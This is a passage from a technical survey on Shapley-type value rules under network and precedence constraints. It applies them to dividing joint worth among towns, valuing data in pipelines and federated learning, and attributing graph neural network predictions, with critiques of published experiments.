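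Murnighan and Roth had found a similar pattern in *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study* (1977). One strong player bargained with two weaker players under six conditions. Messages and public announcements of the divisions tended to reduce the strong player's payoff, but the results over all six conditions were again close to the Shapley value.

These experiments are an imperfect test of rules for infeasible coalitions. Two left-shoe owners could agree to hold out together, although they had nothing to sell. If that counts as forming a coalition, every coalition is feasible, so the axioms of Hellman and Peretz also lead to the Shapley value. The strong player also owned a scarce good, which people may regard differently from a convenient position. Only 17 of the 500 agreements in the 1980 experiment included everyone. Most were deals between the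 right-shoe owner and one other player, so the match concerns average earnings over many deals and is weak evidence of how a whole group would divide a joint result.

Experiments that restrict communication or trade are closer to the road example in one respect. *How communication links influence coalition bargaining* (2003) studied bargaining among three people who could not always communicate directly. The restrictions strongly affected the outcome, and the results suggest that someone with weak alternatives benefits from a restricted network, especially if the others must communicate through that person. This supports the idea that position brings bargaining power, though a communication channel differs from a link that production requires.

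*Bargaining and network structure* (2007) examined buyers and sellers who could trade only with people they were linked to. When the researchers connected two separate networks, the effect depended strongly on which people the new link joined. The link could change payoffs even for people it did not join, as the Myerson value also allows. Myerson's fairness condition requires the two people joined by a new link to gain equally. The experiment does not show whether they did, because it tested a different bargaining model.

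All the efficient rules also assume that the players obtain the full joint worth. Agranov and Elliott, in *Commitment and (In)efficiency*, found that players in small matching markets can fail to do so, even when they have full information and an equal, efficient division is possible. Across three markets, the share of inefficient matches rose from 0% to 49% and then 70% as the strategies needed for efficiency became more complicated. People with better outside matches used them to obtain higher payoffs. In the towns' case, a rule for dividing 120 fairly is of limited use if bargaining leaves them with 60.

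### What would decide between the rules

The most useful fact about the towns is what A and C would do without B. If they would operate separately without affecting each other, the sum of their separate worths describes a real alternative. B's effect on the total is then as factual as any other marginal contribution, and the restated null-player axiom leaves out something important. If A and C would compete for one customer or draw on the same water, an analyst needs to know what they earn when both operate before using the Myerson value.

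If B can refuse a link, a rule also should not make B worse off for connecting C. Adding this condition to the axioms of Hellman and Peretz raises the least B can get from 0 to 30, because B can already get 30 with A alone. This excludes the average over connected orders, but it doesn't single out another rule, because B could still get anything from 30 to 45.

One more axiom would single out one rule. In the game where every nonempty coalition is worth 1, the first arrival gets everything, so B's expected payoff is b. If the three towns should split that 1 equally, because any of them could have produced it alone, then b must be 1/3. The road example then gives A 55, B 30 and C 35, and B neither gains nor loses from its link to C. Another way to choose b is to use records of which town actually starts. If B starts half of all projects of this kind, and the mirror-image orders are equally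 common, then 22.5 is B's average marginal contribution, whether or not B would accept it as payment.

If the towns decide to count B's effect on separated players, they still have to choose among 55, 60 and 70. The choice depends on who can withhold cooperation and what they can withhold. The Myerson value suits cases where either town on a link can break it and both should gain equally from keeping it. The average tree solution is easier to defend when everyone on one side of a link acts as a bloc and the average gain should be the same on both sides. The position value is more natural when the links are the contributions, for instance when the towns at a pipe's two ends pay equally to build and maintain it.

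## Valuing data that passes through a pipeline or network

The data behind an AI model often have a natural starting order, unlike the three towns. One firm may collect images, another may rotate and blur them to make more, and a third may correct the labels before a developer trains the model in several stages. File histories and timestamps can show which contributions were derived from which others. Data Shapley, the ordinary Shapley value with datasets or data points as players, does not use these records and averages over every order. Several newer rules do use them, and their designers argue that this pays contributors more fairly.

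### Contributions in ordered groups

Zheng and colleagues sort contributions into groups $G_1,\dots,G_Q$ that follow the order of production. A contribution that depends on another goes into a later group, and contributions in the same group count as peers. Their rule, Asymmetric Data Shapley, keeps everything from earlier groups in place and applies the Shapley formula among the peers. If $U_{q-1}$ contains all the contributions in the groups before $G_q$, then a contribution u in $G_q$ receives

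$$\phi_u=\frac{1}{|G_q|}\sum_{S\subseteq G_q\setminus\{u\}}\binom{|G_q|-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(U_{q-1}\cup S\cup\{u\})-v(U_{q-1}\cup S)\big]$$

This is Faigle and Kern's precedence value for constraints that form layers. The payments to each group add up to exactly what the group adds to everything before it, a property that Zheng and colleagues call group efficiency:

$$\sum_{u\in G_q}\phi_u=v(U_q)-v(U_{q-1})$$

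Later contributions therefore cannot reduce what earlier ones receive. The rule also uses the worths of far fewer coalitions than Data Shapley does. For nine contributions in three groups of three, it uses only 22 of the 512 coalitions.

For large groups, one can sample the orders of the peers. The group totals stay exact however small the sample, because the shares in every order add up to the group's whole gain. Zheng and colleagues also tried doing part of the work with a model that needs less computation. For the same number of full evaluations, this reduced the mean squared sampling error by about 58% on one dataset and 65% on another, but the total computing time was about three times as long, so it had no clear advantage overall.

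The axioms restated for feasible coalitions determine a single rule here, because the groups come in only one order and every coalition of peers can form. In the example of the road between the towns, the same axioms did not determine B's share.

The label audit shows what the rule changes. Suppose the data alone are worth a, and the audit raises this to a + γ. Asymmetric Data Shapley pays a for the data and γ for the audit. Data Shapley also needs x, the worth of an audit with no data to check, and its payments are

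$$\phi_{\text{data}}=a+\frac{\gamma-x}{2},\qquad \phi_{\text{audit}}=\frac{\gamma+x}{2}$$

If a is 60 and γ is 20, the audit gets 10 when x is 0 and 20 when x is 20. The production records cannot show which value of x is right.

Zero is a much more natural choice than 20, however, because an audit has no value without data to check. If x is 0, the two rules disagree only about the 20 that the data and the audit produce together. Data Shapley splits it equally because neither could produce it alone, while Asymmetric Data Shapley gives it all to the audit because the audit came second. The equal split is easier to defend if the data supplier could have refused the audit. Giving the audit all 20 makes more sense if the developer already owned the data and only had to decide whether to buy the audit.

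### Paying for copies

Records of how data was produced matter most when someone copies it. Under Data Shapley, a firm that packages other people's data could take half the total value just by duplicating that data. Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, which presented an early version of this approach.

Zheng and colleagues later simulated 100 markets, each with three raw datasets and a classifier that does not change if every example appears twice. Under Data Shapley, adding a full set of copies cut the raw data's payment to half, and adding a second set cut it to a third. Under Asymmetric Data Shapley, the whole payment still went to the raw data. Both results follow from the formulas, so the simulation illustrates how the rules differ but doesn't test which is fairer.

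Data Shapley can also underpay useful work in the same markets. In another version, the first addition was extra examples of the rarer class, which improved the model on average. These examples earned almost nothing under Data Shapley, which credited most of the gain to the raw data. Under Asymmetric Data Shapley, they earned payment for the full improvement.

Zheng and colleagues then built 100 markets from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Two suppliers provided overlapping sets of images, some with conflicting labels. A service removed the duplicates, and a final contributor supplied an exact copy of the cleaned data. The table shows the average payments in percentage points of balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. Data Shapley requires worths for coalitions that the pipeline never produces, so Zheng and colleagues tried four ways to assign them.

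| Rule and treatment of other coalitions | Raw data | Removing duplicates | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley, train on whatever is present | 23.5 | 0.2 | 14.4 |
| Data Shapley, ignore contributions whose inputs are missing | 37.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Data Shapley, add the missing inputs | 17.0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Data Shapley, use the baseline accuracy | 42.3 | 4.2 | −8.5 |
| Asymmetric Data Shapley, any treatment | 36.6 | 1.4 | 0 |

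The copy can be valued at 14.4 points or at −8.5, although the actual pipeline is unchanged. This is a serious problem for a market that has to justify its payments.

The second row ignores contributions whose inputs are missing. This is the same as the permission rule for hierarchies, in which a coalition earns the worth of its largest feasible part. The copy also gets nothing under this rule. Removing duplicates adds 1.4 points and requires both suppliers and the service, so each of the three gets a third of that gain. A market can therefore protect the original suppliers from copies and still give them a share in improvements that depend on their data.

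### Copies of copies

Some data histories cannot be described by a single sequence of groups. Lee and colleagues tested their Priority-Aware Shapley Value, which combines precedence constraints with a weight for each player, on a market with eight providers of 100 images each. Owner supplies original images, and Anchor supplies altered versions of them. Four generators supply synthetic images, half from a model trained on Owner's images and half from one trained on Anchor's. Copier takes half its images from Owner and half from Anchor. Poisoner does the same but attaches false labels. The worth of a coalition is the accuracy of a classifier that labels each test image according to its 20 nearest neighbours.

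The table shows the credit each participant receives for MNIST, in percentage points of accuracy. The two-layer rule puts Owner first and treats everyone else as peers. The precedence value also puts Anchor's images before anything derived from them.

| Provider | Data Shapley | Two layers | Precedence value | Precedence value with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 9.6 | 52.7 | 52.7 | 52.7 |
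| Anchor | 11.5 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| Four generators together | 49.5 | 24.5 | 20.6 | 24.1 |
| Copier | 8.5 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Poisoner | 1.8 | −1.8 | −1.4 | −0.9 |

Under Data Shapley, Owner gets less than Anchor and every generator, although all their images derive from Owner's. Copier gets nearly as much as Owner. The other rules put Owner well ahead of everyone else. On CIFAR10, a collection of colour photographs, they raise Owner's payment from 9.4 to 50.8, although Data Shapley already paid Owner more than all but one of the other providers there. Owner comes first in every permitted order, so these rules always pay it the value its images achieve alone. The change in Anchor's payment is more informative. It roughly doubles once the rule accounts for other providers building on Anchor's images, which a two-layer rule cannot represent.

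The last column adds weights of 32 for Anchor and 1,024 each for Copier and Poisoner, so all three tend to arrive later. Lee and colleagues intend this as a penalty, and it does lower Anchor's payment. But Poisoner's charge shrinks from 1.4 to 0.9, probably because false labels do less damage in a larger training set. The unweighted estimate varied by about 0.5 between runs, so the exact size of this change is uncertain. On CIFAR10, the same weights raised Copier's payment from about −0.5 to 0.2. Later arrival is therefore an unreliable penalty for bad data, and a market that wants to penalise false labels should charge for them directly.

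Lee and colleagues also raised the weight of one type of provider at a time, up to 2,048. For the generators, Copier and Poisoner, the payments approached what they would be if that type had to come after the others wherever the constraints allow. Anchor's payment did not approach any such limit, as the theory predicts for a provider whose images others build on.

### Data in a graph

Some data are useful mainly because of their connections. A graph neural network can classify a research paper using both its own text and information from the papers linked to it. An unlabelled paper can therefore help train the model by adding information about a labelled neighbour.

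*Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (Chi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a contribution tree to trace the routes data takes through a graph. Each labelled node starts a branch, with its neighbours below it and their neighbours below them, for as many levels as the neural network has layers. A root representing the training objective joins the branches. Each appearance of a node in the tree is a separate player, and the node's value is the sum of the values of its appearances.

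The rule averages over the orders in which each player arrives before everyone below it in the tree, and those below follow it without interruption. The first condition is a precedence constraint, and the second comes from Winter's value for groups within groups. Chi and colleagues prove that these are exactly the orders of a depth-first traversal, which follows each branch to its end before starting another.

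Suppose P and Q are labelled papers, P has links to R and S, Q has a link to S, and the network looks only one link away. There are five players, because S appears once under P and once under Q. They have 120 possible orders, of which 20 put each labelled paper before its neighbours. Only four also finish one branch before starting the other:

- P, R, S, Q, S
- P, S, R, Q, S
- Q, S, P, R, S
- Q, S, P, S, R

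Requiring P before its neighbours is easy to justify, since they help only by passing information to P. Finishing one branch before starting another is more of a choice, since a developer could train on part of P's branch and part of Q's. This order saves computation because once a branch is complete, the information it passes to its labelled node no longer changes.

The method still needs many training runs. On a graph of Amazon photography products, a single ordering would take 147,664. Chi and colleagues cut this to 6,258 by assuming that the neighbours visited late in each branch add nothing.

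They tested the values on six graphs by removing the highest-valued unlabelled nodes first and retraining the model. A better ranking should make accuracy fall faster. Removing nodes in the order given by their rule consistently caused the largest fall, especially over the first 10% to 20% of nodes, and on most graphs the rule beat Data Shapley by a considerable margin. The advantage was smaller for labelled nodes, where the two rules did about equally well on several graphs.

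The values also identify useful links. On Cora, a network of research papers, the 8% of links with the highest values were enough to match the full graph's accuracy. With 10% of the links, accuracy reached 72.9%, compared with 71.3% with all of them.

The comparison with Data Shapley changes both the permitted orders and the players, because the Data Shapley version treats each node as one player instead of splitting it into appearances. Chi and colleagues tested the restricted orders more directly by dropping each condition in turn, and both simpler versions did worse on all six graphs. This is good evidence that both conditions, including the one that seemed less natural, help to find the nodes the model depends on.

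### Choosing data and paying for it

Removing valuable nodes tests how well a rule selects data. Zheng and colleagues ran two more selection tests, one on purchases and one on derived data.

In the first simulation, a firm wants a language model to answer consumer surveys. It buys data over 30 rounds and trains the model further after each purchase. In every round, three providers each offer 50 product ratings, and the firm can afford only one set. In the three sets, 30%, 60% and 90% of the ratings come from people with the wrong preferences, which the simulation generates from a separate model. The firm buys the set with the highest value under Asymmetric Data Shapley or leave-one-out, or picks a set at random.

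Over 15 runs with each of four language models, Asymmetric Data Shapley reduced the error in estimated preferences fastest and finished with the lowest error. Leave-one-out can make one data set look unimportant when the other two contain similar information. A poor purchase also affects later rounds, because the next round starts from the model that purchase produced.

The three sets on offer in a round are peers, so Asymmetric Data Shapley is their ordinary Shapley value, starting from the current model. We can therefore learn little from this result about restricted orders. It supports averaging over coalitions instead of using leave-one-out, although the Shapley value needs seven trial training runs per round and leave-one-out needs four. Since the firm will use only one set, a simpler approach would be to train on each set alone and buy the best. That would take three trial runs per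 round, but the experiment did not include it.

The second test does compare different orders. In it, a firm already owns a raw dataset and can add examples derived from it, such as slightly altered images. Zheng and colleagues created 100 markets from each of three sources: census records, handwritten digits and handwritten letters. Each census market had 1,000 raw examples and 600 derived ones. Each rule ranked the derived examples, and the firm then added or removed up to 30% of them.

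Adding the examples that Asymmetric Data Shapley ranked highest, or removing those it ranked lowest, generally gave better accuracy than following Data Shapley, leave-one-out or a random order. Data Shapley probably did worse because it also considers coalitions without the raw data, so it credits a derived example for information the firm already has. The choice of examples mattered, because adding derived examples at random improved average accuracy only on the census data.

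This is a sound reason to use the restricted rule for that decision, but much weaker evidence that the resulting payments would be fair. The firm kept all its raw data, so the test could not show how to divide money between the people who supplied the raw data and those who altered it, which is where the two rules disagree most. Selection also depends only on the ranking. A firm that can buy one of two datasets makes the same choice whether their values are 90 and 10 or 51 and 49, but the difference would matter a great deal to the suppliers.

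Lee and colleagues make a related point about priorities. A valuation is usually the final product, so no later task can provide an undisputed measure of its quality. An experiment on payment would need suppliers who can respond to what they are paid, for instance by collecting more data, copying data or leaving the market. None of these tests included such suppliers.

### When only some clients take part

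In federated learning, a server trains a model on data that stay with their owners, known as clients. In each round, the server chooses some clients, sends them the current model and combines the updates they return. The other clients return no updates in that round, so the worth of any coalition that includes one of them is missing.

Wang and co-authors proposed a round-by-round Shapley value for this setting in 2020. In each round, it starts from the previous round's model and divides the improvement among the clients who took part. A client's total value is the sum over all rounds. Zheng and colleagues show that this is Asymmetric Data Shapley with one group per round, if each client's participation in a round counts as a separate contribution and the current model carries everything relevant from earlier rounds.

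Two clients with identical data can receive very different amounts. Suppose the server chooses client X first, and accuracy rises by 5 points. It then chooses client Y, whose data add only 1 point because the model has already learned most of what they contain. X gets 5 and Y gets 1, but the payments would have been reversed if the server had chosen Y first. If the server chooses at random, X and Y have the same expected payment, but their actual payments can still differ widely, especially when there are few rounds.

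Fan and co-authors estimate the missing worths. They arrange the worths in a matrix with a row for each round and a column for each coalition. If the rows follow similar patterns, the matrix is approximately low-rank, meaning a few patterns explain nearly all its entries. A matrix-completion algorithm can then estimate the missing entries from the known ones, which makes it possible to compute a Shapley value for every client in each round.

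In the simplest case, each row is a multiple of the others. Suppose X and Y have identical data and both take part in round 1, but only X takes part in round 2:

| Round | {X} | {Y} | {X,Y} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | unknown | unknown |

The round-by-round value gives X 2 + 2 = 4 and Y 2 + 0 = 2. The known entries in round 2 are half of those in round 1, so matrix completion fills both gaps with 2. Each client then gets 2 for the first round and 1 for the second, a total of 3.

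Estimation suits this problem better than it suits the missing road between towns A and C, because the server could have chosen Y. But it pays Y for a round in which Y did no work. The payments can also exceed the model's actual improvement. If Y's data were different from X's, the two together might have improved the model by 3 in round 2, and the payments would add up to 3 although the actual improvement was 2. Equal payment for identical data seems right when Y was left out because the server didn't choose it, but it is harder to justify when Y was offline or refused to take part.

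### Who declares the order

All the rules with precedence constraints need somebody to say what came first, and contributors have an interest in the answer. Suppose U contains everything upstream, and G and H are the next two groups. Zheng and colleagues show that swapping G and H moves an amount |I| from one to the other, where

$$I=v(U\cup G)+v(U\cup H)-v(U)-v(U\cup G\cup H)$$

I is how much more a contributor gets by coming first than by coming second, so it is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. The identical data of X and Y are substitutes. Either client's data alone would add 5 to the original model and the two together would add 6, so I is 5 + 5 − 6 = 4. For the label audit, I is −γ if an audit alone is worth nothing, so the auditor would lose the whole payment by coming first.

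Suppliers of replaceable data therefore have a reason to register early, even if their data are not ready, while contributors whose work completes someone else's have a reason to wait. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not stop people from manipulating timestamps, records of origin or the boundaries between contributions.

Copiers can also benefit from hiding their copying. A copy of a dataset worth 60 earns nothing if the records identify it as a copy, but it earns 30 if it passes as independent raw data and joins the first group. Mistaking independent data for a copy harms honest suppliers. Two firms that independently collect the same public data should be peers, but a market that relies only on timestamps would give everything to the one that registered first.

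If the order is uncertain, a market can calculate the payments under each plausible order and report the range. Zheng and colleagues tried this with three services that work on the same images: correcting labels, removing duplicates and restoring damaged features. In the case with the most duplicates, the payment to a service could vary by about 2 percentage points of accuracy on average if the order was unknown. Logs from 400 earlier runs cut this to 0.6 points, provided the services followed the same pattern of orders throughout. If the market paid each service its minimum first, it would need to hold back 1.1% of the total with the logs, or 3.6% without them.

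Lee and colleagues show how much a declared order can matter, using a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The players are 12 features from US census records. One version of the order puts age, race, sex and native country before everything else. Another uses 26 more detailed constraints that ChatGPT suggested, such as education before occupation. The two versions gave noticeably different values. Adding or removing a single constraint from the detailed version usually changed the values by less than 5% overall, but a few constraints had much larger effects. An analyst can use these results to decide which constraints to check first, though ChatGPT's suggestion is a weak basis for any of them.

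Raising each feature's weight from 1/256 to 256 moved it later in the orders. This lowered the value of age, sex and race, and raised the value of native country, relationship and occupation. The value of capital gains first fell and then rose. Capital gains add least to the prediction when they come after marital status but before capital losses, which happens in 39% of orders when the weights are equal. This case disappears at either extreme, because capital gains come before both features at very low weights and after both at very high weights. An analyst who tested only the extremes could miss how low the value falls in between.

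Accurate records don't determine which priorities should count. Lee and colleagues tested the generalized value, which penalises violations of priority but does not forbid them, on 20 language models. They combined the models' answers to 80 prompts and had another model score the result out of 10. GPT-4's ordinary Shapley value was 1.26. With the same answers and scores, it rose to 6.85 under a strong priority for models that users had preferred in Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing answers, and fell to 1.05 when an equally strong priority for open-source models was added. Lee and colleagues treat the balance between priorities as the evaluator's preference, but in a market the evaluator may also be the buyer. Contributors would then have good reason to insist that the priorities be settled before anyone sees the payments, as Zheng and colleagues require for the order of their groups.

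## Explaining predictions when features are linked or ordered

Several methods use links or causal orders among a model's features to divide the credit for a prediction between them. For example, words in a sentence follow one another, pixels in a photograph have neighbours, and bonds join the atoms of a molecule. Other features, such as education and pay, may cause one another.

Unlike towns A and C, two unconnected words or atoms usually have a worth, because the model returns a number for any set of features once something replaces the missing ones. Ignoring that number saves computation. It may also make the explanation more faithful to how the model reaches its prediction, since outputs for unrealistic inputs can mislead, but this benefit is harder to demonstrate than the saving in computation.

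### Neighbouring words and pixels

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) proposed two early methods of this kind in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*. One of their examples is a film review that begins "It is not heartwarming or entertaining". The effect of "not" depends mainly on the words near it. The worth of a set of words is the log probability of the predicted class when padding replaces all the other words.

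L-Shapley, where L stands for "local", computes a word's Shapley value as if only the words within k steps of it existed. If this neighbourhood $N_k(i)$ has m words, including i, then

$$\hat\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq N_k(i),\;i\in T}\frac{(t-1)!\,(m-t)!}{m!}\big[v(T)-v(T\setminus\{i\})\big]$$

where t is the number of words in T. For a text of 20 words and k = 2, this takes about 320 model evaluations instead of more than a million.

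C-Shapley (C for "connected") counts only what a word adds to unbroken runs of words within its neighbourhood. It drops "It not heartwarming", which skips a word, but keeps "not heartwarming". The number of evaluations per word grows with k² instead of exponentially.

Chen and colleagues prove that L-Shapley equals the Shapley value if a word is independent of everything outside its neighbourhood, whichever neighbours are known and whether or not the label is known. If the dependence is at most ε on their information measure, the expected error is at most 4ε. The error bound for C-Shapley is 6ε, and it also requires the word to be nearly independent of words that do not touch a run containing it, given the rest of that run.

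These conditions are demanding because they must hold even when none of the neighbours is known. This rules out text whose distant words share a topic, as they do in a film review. The theorems also use conditional probabilities as worths, whereas the experiments used padding. The theorems identify cases in which the shortcuts are harmless, but they do not show that ordinary text is one of them.

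C-Shapley is closely related to the Myerson value. If the worth of a broken set of words is the sum of its runs' worths, and the neighbourhood covers the whole text, the two should be equal. A run of u words then has the weight

$$\frac{(u-1)!\,b!}{(u+b)!}$$

where b is the number of words next to the run. Connected coalitions have the same weight in the exact formula for the Myerson value.

The published formula sets b to 2 everywhere, which is wrong for runs that reach the start or end of the text. If {A,C} is worth 0, the formula gives the three towns 8, 11.5 and 4.5, a total of 24 instead of 120. *GStarX* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out the error, but the last line of its correction has b instead of b!, which halves the weight of a set with three neighbours. The formula's error did not affect the original experiments, which estimated C-Shapley by fitting a regression to short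 runs.

Those experiments covered classifiers for film reviews, news articles and questions from Yahoo! Answers. Each method ranked the words in 1,000 test examples, and Chen and colleagues then masked the highest-ranked words and measured how much the odds of the predicted class fell. The competing methods were LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, and two ways of estimating the Shapley value from samples.

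L-Shapley did best on the film reviews, and both new methods beat the others on the news articles. C-Shapley did best by a large margin on the questions. L-Shapley did poorly there, probably because the classifier relied on phrases longer than L-Shapley's three-word limit. C-Shapley also did best on images of handwritten digits and of deer and horses.

Every method was limited to four model evaluations per feature. With so few evaluations, estimates of the ordinary Shapley value are noisy, and noise alone could explain why they ranked the features less well. The results show that structure helps when computation is limited, but not that C-Shapley would beat an exact Shapley value.

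### Sharing the surplus with neighbours

GStarX, the method of Zhang and colleagues, explains graph neural networks, in which each node repeatedly combines its own information with its neighbours'. It scores nodes with a value that Hamiache and Navarro published in 2020. The calculation starts from the surplus that a connected coalition S creates with a neighbour j:

$$p(j,S)=v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)-v(\{j\})$$

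It then creates an associated game, in which S also receives a small fraction τ of its surplus with each neighbour:

$$v^*(S)=v(S)+\tau\sum_{j\in N(S)}p(j,S)$$

Here N(S) is the set of neighbours of S. A disconnected coalition again gets the sum of its components' worths. As this step is repeated, the worths converge to a limit, which does not depend on τ if τ is small enough. A player's Hamiache–Navarro value is what that player is worth alone in the limit. The table shows the calculation for the three towns with τ = 0.1.

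| Coalition | Original worth | After one round | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 37.5 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 60 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 22.5 |
| A and B | 60 | 66 | 97.5 |
| B and C | 30 | 39 | 82.5 |
| All three | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The defining axiom is associated consistency, which requires a rule to give the same payoffs in the original game and the associated game. Together with continuity and a condition on games in which cooperation creates no surplus, it determines the value uniquely. For an end player such as A, the result is

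$$\phi_A=\tfrac12v(A)+\tfrac14\big[v(AB)-v(B)\big]+\tfrac14\big[v(ABC)-v(BC)\big]$$

The position value also gives payoffs of 37.5, 60 and 22.5, and the two rules give the same payoffs in every game on a line of three players.

Zhang and colleagues chose this value because they find Myerson's fairness condition unrealistic. They argue that cutting a link between a hub and a node with no other links should matter less to the hub than to the other node. For example, in "quite good", the word "quite" has no sentiment without "good", but "good" is still positive without "quite".

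The Hamiache–Navarro value does not always behave this way. If the link between A and B is cut, A's payoff falls by 37.5 and that of B, the hub, falls by 45. On a line of three, the end player loses more only if it adds less surplus to the other two together than to the middle player alone. When only two nodes are linked, as in "quite good" by itself, both lose the same amount, as Myerson's condition requires. The objection to equal losses may be sound, but it does not support the Hamiache–Navarro value as the replacement.

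### What the GStarX tests measured

Zhang and colleagues tested GStarX on three sets of molecules, two sets of sentences and one set of artificial graphs. They removed the selected nodes to see how far the predicted probability fell, then kept only those nodes to see whether the prediction held. Their score combines the two tests, runs from 0 to 1 and adjusts for the size of the explanation. An explanation that leaves the prediction unchanged in both tests scores 0.5.

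The table gives each method's best score over eight explanation sizes. GraphSVX and SubgraphX both use Shapley values, and SubgraphX must return a connected piece of the graph. Three other methods, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and OrphicX, averaged just under 0.5.

| Dataset | GraphSVX | SubgraphX | GStarX |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA2Motifs (artificial) | 0.502 | 0.605 | 0.582 |
| BACE (molecules) | 0.507 | 0.552 | 0.593 |
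| BBBP (molecules) | 0.535 | 0.561 | 0.523 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 0.521 | 0.525 | 0.617 |
| GraphSST2 (sentences) | 0.505 | 0.549 | 0.552 |
| Twitter (sentences) | 0.499 | 0.549 | 0.572 |
| Average | 0.511 | 0.557 | 0.573 |

GStarX had the highest average, but its lead over SubgraphX was small, and its largest win came from only 20 test molecules. It also scored highest when the researchers explained two other kinds of network, one on molecules and one on sentences. The methods differ in how they sample and select nodes as well as in the value they use. For graphs of more than ten nodes, GStarX averages over small sampled subgraphs. The tests did not include a version of GStarX that used Shapley values, so they could not show whether the Hamiache–Navarro value was responsible for the difference. GStarX took 31 seconds per molecule on average, compared with 76 for SubgraphX and 3 for GraphSVX.

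Chemists know that nitro groups, each made of a nitrogen atom and two oxygen atoms, can cause mutations. In one MUTAG molecule, GStarX selected only the oxygen atoms, and this disconnected set had a better fidelity score than the complete nitro groups. Connected explanations therefore do not necessarily score better on fidelity. Neither SubgraphX nor methods that select bonds could have returned the oxygen-only set.

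The network may have learned to detect oxygen. But several loose oxygen atoms do not form a molecule, and the network was never trained on such an input. A high score could reflect an odd response to that input rather than how the network classifies real molecules.

### Interactions between nodes

A score for each node does not show which nodes work together. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*, add this information with the Myerson–Taylor index. For two nodes i and j joining a set T, the interaction is what they add together beyond what they add separately:

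$$\delta_{ij}(T)=v^L(T\cup\{i,j\})-v^L(T\cup\{i\})-v^L(T\cup\{j\})+v^L(T)$$

where $v^L$ is Myerson's restricted game. In the version for pairs, each node keeps its solo worth, and each pair gets

$$\Psi_{ij}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1}\delta_{ij}(T)$$

For the towns, this gives 70 to A and B, 40 to B and C, and 10 to A and C, which add up to 120. Splitting each pair's amount equally gives the Myerson value of 40 for A, 55 for B and 25 for C. A and C have a positive interaction even though they have no direct link, because the three towns together save more than the combined savings of the two linked pairs.

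Five axioms determine the index. Under one of them, a node has no interactions if it adds only its solo worth when it joins separate components into a connected group. B therefore counts as a contributor in the game where only all three towns together save anything, whereas it does not under Hellman and Peretz's null-player axiom.

MAGE, the explanation method built on the index, searches for connected groups of nodes with the strongest total interactions. Bui and colleagues compared it with eight other methods on ten datasets and three kinds of graph network. Eight of the datasets have a known answer, such as a motif planted in an artificial graph or a chemical group that makes a molecule mutagenic.

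On artificial graphs containing a house shape or a ring of five nodes, MAGE had an F1 score of 0.858, compared with 0.634 for the next best method. F1 measures how well the selected nodes match the known answer, and a perfect match scores 1. On mutagenic molecules, MAGE identified the chemical groups perfectly for one type of network, while the next best method scored 0.595 on a scale adjusted for chance.

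The two sets of sentences have no known correct explanations, so the researchers used fidelity. MAGE scored 0.337 and 0.471, compared with 0.273 and 0.425 for GStarX, and needed about 2,000 to 3,000 model queries instead of 17,000 to 20,000. It also led on a version of fidelity that removes or keeps nodes partly at random to reduce the effect of unfamiliar inputs.

Some of the accuracy measures favour connected answers by construction. One compares the selected links with the links in the known motif, so a set of atoms with no bonds between them scores 0.5, the same as guessing, however important those atoms are. GStarX scored between 0.46 and 0.54 on this measure in all eight main tests. This bias is only part of the reason for its poor results, because GStarX also had a low F1 score on the house and ring graphs, and F1 counts nodes instead of links. It scored 0.18, slightly below the 0.2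 expected from choosing five of the 25 nodes at random.

The most useful test kept MAGE's search method and changed only the index or the requirement that each group be connected:

| Index | Groups must be connected | F1, house or ring | F1, house or grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Shapley | No | 0.699 | 0.634 |
| Based on Shapley | Yes | 0.709 | 0.636 |
| Based on Myerson | No | 0.854 | 0.819 |
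| Based on Myerson | Yes | 0.858 | 0.832 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the index. This is better evidence for Myerson's restriction than a comparison between complete methods, but the known answers are still connected shapes. They also describe how the researchers made the graphs, which may not be how the network classifies them. A house is a five-node ring with one extra link, so a network could tell houses from rings without recognising the whole house.

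### When the links mislead

Myerson's restriction assumes that disconnected parts of the input contribute independently. Graph networks pass messages only along links, but they often violate this assumption because they combine information from all the nodes at the end.

Suppose two nitro groups, P and Q, are joined by a carbon atom X. One model outputs 1 if at least one nitro group is present, and another outputs 1 only if both are. Neither model uses X. The table gives the credit for P, X and Q in that order, treating each nitro group as one player.

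| Rule | One group is enough | Both groups are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Myerson value | 2/3, −1/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Hamiache–Navarro value | 3/4, −1/2, 3/4 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |

The first model is like the example of the two towns that serve one customer. The restricted game counts the output of 1 twice, so both structured rules give X negative credit. In the second model, P and Q together are enough without X, but the restricted game assigns the pair 0 and credits X for connecting them. The Hamiache–Navarro value ranks X first.

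A test based on rankings would miss the error in the first model, because P and Q still rank highest, but it could detect the error in the second. In both cases, the bonds correctly describe the molecule but do not describe what the models compute.

Bui and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their index. It lets all nodes in a connected component share information, but a three-layer graph network passes messages only three links away. The restriction can therefore be too loose within a component and too strict between components.

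### Faster calculation with a substitute model

Structure can also speed up a calculation without changing the target values. In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) query the original model on a sample of coalitions and fit a tensor network as a small substitute for the table of coalition worths. The network has one small array of numbers for each node. The arrays of linked nodes share an index, and the size of that index limits how much information can pass along the link.

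To get Shapley values from the substitute, they include each player independently with probability t. If $\tilde v(t)$ is the expected worth and $\partial_i\tilde v(t)$ is how much it changes when i goes from absent to present, then

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\partial_i\tilde v(t)\,dt$$

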